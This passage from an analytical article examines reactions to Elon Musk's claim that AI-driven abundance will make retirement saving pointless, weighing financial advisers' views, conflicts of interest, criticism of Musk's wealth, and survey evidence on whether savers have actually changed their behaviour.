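Other members of the group were more concerned about who would benefit. They pointed out that earlier technological revolutions had not enriched everyone equally, and that governments would have to organise a universal income. Nosta called this "a coordination problem at the scale of civilization", not a technological one. Musk could be right about the technology and Nosta's objection would still hold. This is the closest either of the two came to agreeing with Musk, but it gives people no reason to stop saving.

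Business Insider's newsletter was more sympathetic to Musk than the specialists were. It said readers could not completely dismiss him, because technology can quickly overturn conventional wisdom. It pointed out that computer programming had looked like a secure career five years earlier, and that the number of horses in the United States fell from 25 million to fewer than two million after engines replaced them. Both examples show that work can disappear quickly, but they don't support giving up savings, because neither shows that those who lose their work will share in what the new technology produces.

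Three financial advisers gave similar answers to the Yahoo Finance columnist Kerry Hannon in May. Noude (2026), in *Retraite : Elon Musk dit d’arrêter d’épargner*, summarises their views in French:

- Conor Kelly of Prime Capital Financial, who admires Musk, thought abundance would make scarce assets such as property more valuable, which is a reason to own some.
- Dan Galli, a planner in Massachusetts, recalled that only some of the futuristic promises of his childhood had come true in 60 years.
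- Pam Krueger, who founded the adviser-matching service Wealthramp, accepted that AI and automation were already lowering some costs. If life turned out cheaper than expected, she said, savers would simply be better prepared.

Krueger's last point works best for people who can save without hardship.

Most of these advisers earn their living from people who save. GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Claims AI Will End Retirement Saving* relies on Adam Bergman, whose company, IRA Financial, provides retirement accounts. Even Terzo's article, which compares Musk's fortune with the average Social Security payment, carries a sponsor's ad for a guide to retirement income. Their arguments may still be right, but their agreement is weak evidence for them because they sell retirement planning. Sanzenbacher's opinion is more useful because he is a university researcher.

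Some of the November coverage reused these reactions. On 2 November, four days after Musk called saving pointless, International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) set his renewed claim against warnings from seven financial and technology experts, apparently the same seven who had spoken in January. Noude's article, published the same day, repeated the reactions from May. Readers could easily have thought that ten specialists had just answered the new post. The specialists would probably have given the same advice again, but they had spoken before the large advances in AI in the second half of the year, so their answers don't show what they thought of those advances.

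### Musk's own wealth

The complaint that Musk is too rich to give this advice began in December 2025. The cartoonist Scott Adams had asked on X whether money would still have value when children with Trump accounts turned 18. Musk replied that either civilisation would be gone or AI and robots would have ended scarcity, and that "either way, money won't matter". One user answered, "Says the guy with half a trillion," according to Soap Central.

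That reply addresses Musk's wealth rather than his argument. The argument is weak because it omits every future between disaster and abundance.

By the time of the October post, Musk's fortune was close to $900 billion and the criticism was harsher. Landymore called the post staggering hypocrisy and calculated that Musk could spend $100 million a day for 20 years without running out. That would cost about $730 billion, leaving him well over $100 billion. Landymore also cited a New York Times report that Musk's charitable foundation gave away $421 million less in 2023 than the required minimum. A column on Prime Financial's website rejected the idea of abandoning retirement planning on the advice of "a man whose wealth could last for hundreds of generations".

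This criticism is fair when it concerns who bears the loss if the forecast fails. Musk has more money at stake in AI than almost anyone, because his fortune is mostly shares in Tesla and SpaceX. But if those shares lost 90% of their value, he would still have about $90 billion. A retired person who had followed his advice would be left with Social Security. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* recalls that Musk has called that program a Ponzi scheme. Most people, unlike Musk, can't afford to be wrong about old age, so they have good reason not to copy his attitude to risk.

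Musk also benefits when people believe him. Fortune (2026) reports that he wants Tesla's Optimus robots to account for 80% of the company's value, and that SpaceX's stock market debut added about $180 billion to his wealth in one day. Investors who expect abundance will pay more for both companies. This financial interest is a reason to give his confidence less weight. He may well be sincere, though, since he has kept most of his wealth in the companies that are supposed to create that abundance.

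Another billionaire, Michael Saylor, disagreed that money would become irrelevant, according to Fore (2026). He has a financial interest in money staying relevant because his company owns a huge amount of bitcoin, which would be worth little if people no longer needed to store wealth.

In TechRadar's *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*, the columnist Lance Ulanoff objects to Musk's argument itself. He writes that resources and energy are limited, that AI consumes a great deal of both, and that a seventh of the world lives in poverty. The point about limits is weaker than it looks, because Musk's prediction requires only enough energy for everyone to live well. The point about poverty is stronger, since the world already grows enough food for everyone and people still go hungry.

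Musk does not appear to have answered the criticism of his wealth after the October post. The closest he came was in March, when Peter Diamandis remarked on the irony of Musk's growing fortune and Musk agreed, saying "pretty much". He did not discuss what would happen to people with less money if he turned out to be wrong.

### Whether anyone saves less

An adviser with almost 35 years' experience wrote for Fox News that the most dangerous part of Musk's message was that "it encourages people to delay action". So far there is no good evidence that it has had this effect on savers.

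Only Business Insider seems to have surveyed savers directly about Musk's idea. In an informal January survey, it asked its newsletter readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving, and about 200 replied. Roughly 94% said they would stick to their savings plans, and 6% said they were not worried about retirement and would let AI handle the future, according to Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*.

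The 6% amounts to about a dozen people. Respondents chose whether to answer, and readers of a business newsletter probably save more than most Americans. The answers also show only what people said they would do, and some of the dozen may have had no savings. The wording was ambiguous too, because letting AI "handle the future" could mean expecting abundance or asking a chatbot to choose investments. Business Insider used the second meaning in a picture caption, which wrongly said that Musk had suggested letting AI run people's 401(k)s.

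Gallup surveyed 5,075 adults aged 21 and over on a related subject between 20 March and 6 April 2026. It drew the sample from its probability-based panel, according to the Associated Press (2026), which gives a far better picture of the country than a newsletter poll. In the past year, 35% had sought financial guidance from a parent, sibling or other relative, and 26% had got information from news, media or social media. About two in ten had turned to a friend, or to an author, speaker or influencer, while fewer had relied on an employer or retirement plan provider (K-LOVE).

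Musk's advice could reach many savers through the social media they already use. But people who get financial information there don't necessarily act on it, and for each of his posts they may see several articles telling them to ignore him.

Another survey, by Gallup and Bentley University, found that Americans became more sceptical of AI in 2026 after two years of growing more positive about it. Young adults' views of AI, including its effect on jobs, worsened the most. Young adults also have the most to lose by putting off saving, so their scepticism may protect them from Musk's advice. But a 25-year-old who expects AI to take their job might save more, or might decide that planning for retirement in 2066 is hopeless.

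Contribution and withdrawal figures from workplace plans would be better evidence than opinions, because they record what people did. The Vanguard figures for 2025 end two weeks after Musk first told people not to save, which is too early to show a response. Later figures would also be hard to interpret. If workers in a plan contributed 8% of their pay on average and one in a hundred stopped because of Musk, the average would fall to 7.92%, and an ordinary change in wages, layoffs or petrol prices could easily hide that.

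Automatic enrolment would also hide some of the effect, because a worker who believes Musk may never fill in the form to opt out. Self-employed people, who have to decide to save each time, might respond more, but they don't appear in workplace plan data. When someone empties a 401(k), the plan's records can show the amount without showing whether the person had a medical bill to pay or was persuaded by Musk's claims.

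There is no evidence that Musk's statements have changed how much people save, because nobody appears to have run a fair test. Such a test would involve showing his remarks to a randomly chosen half of a large group of savers and comparing both halves' contributions a year later. The surveys are too limited to rule out a small effect.
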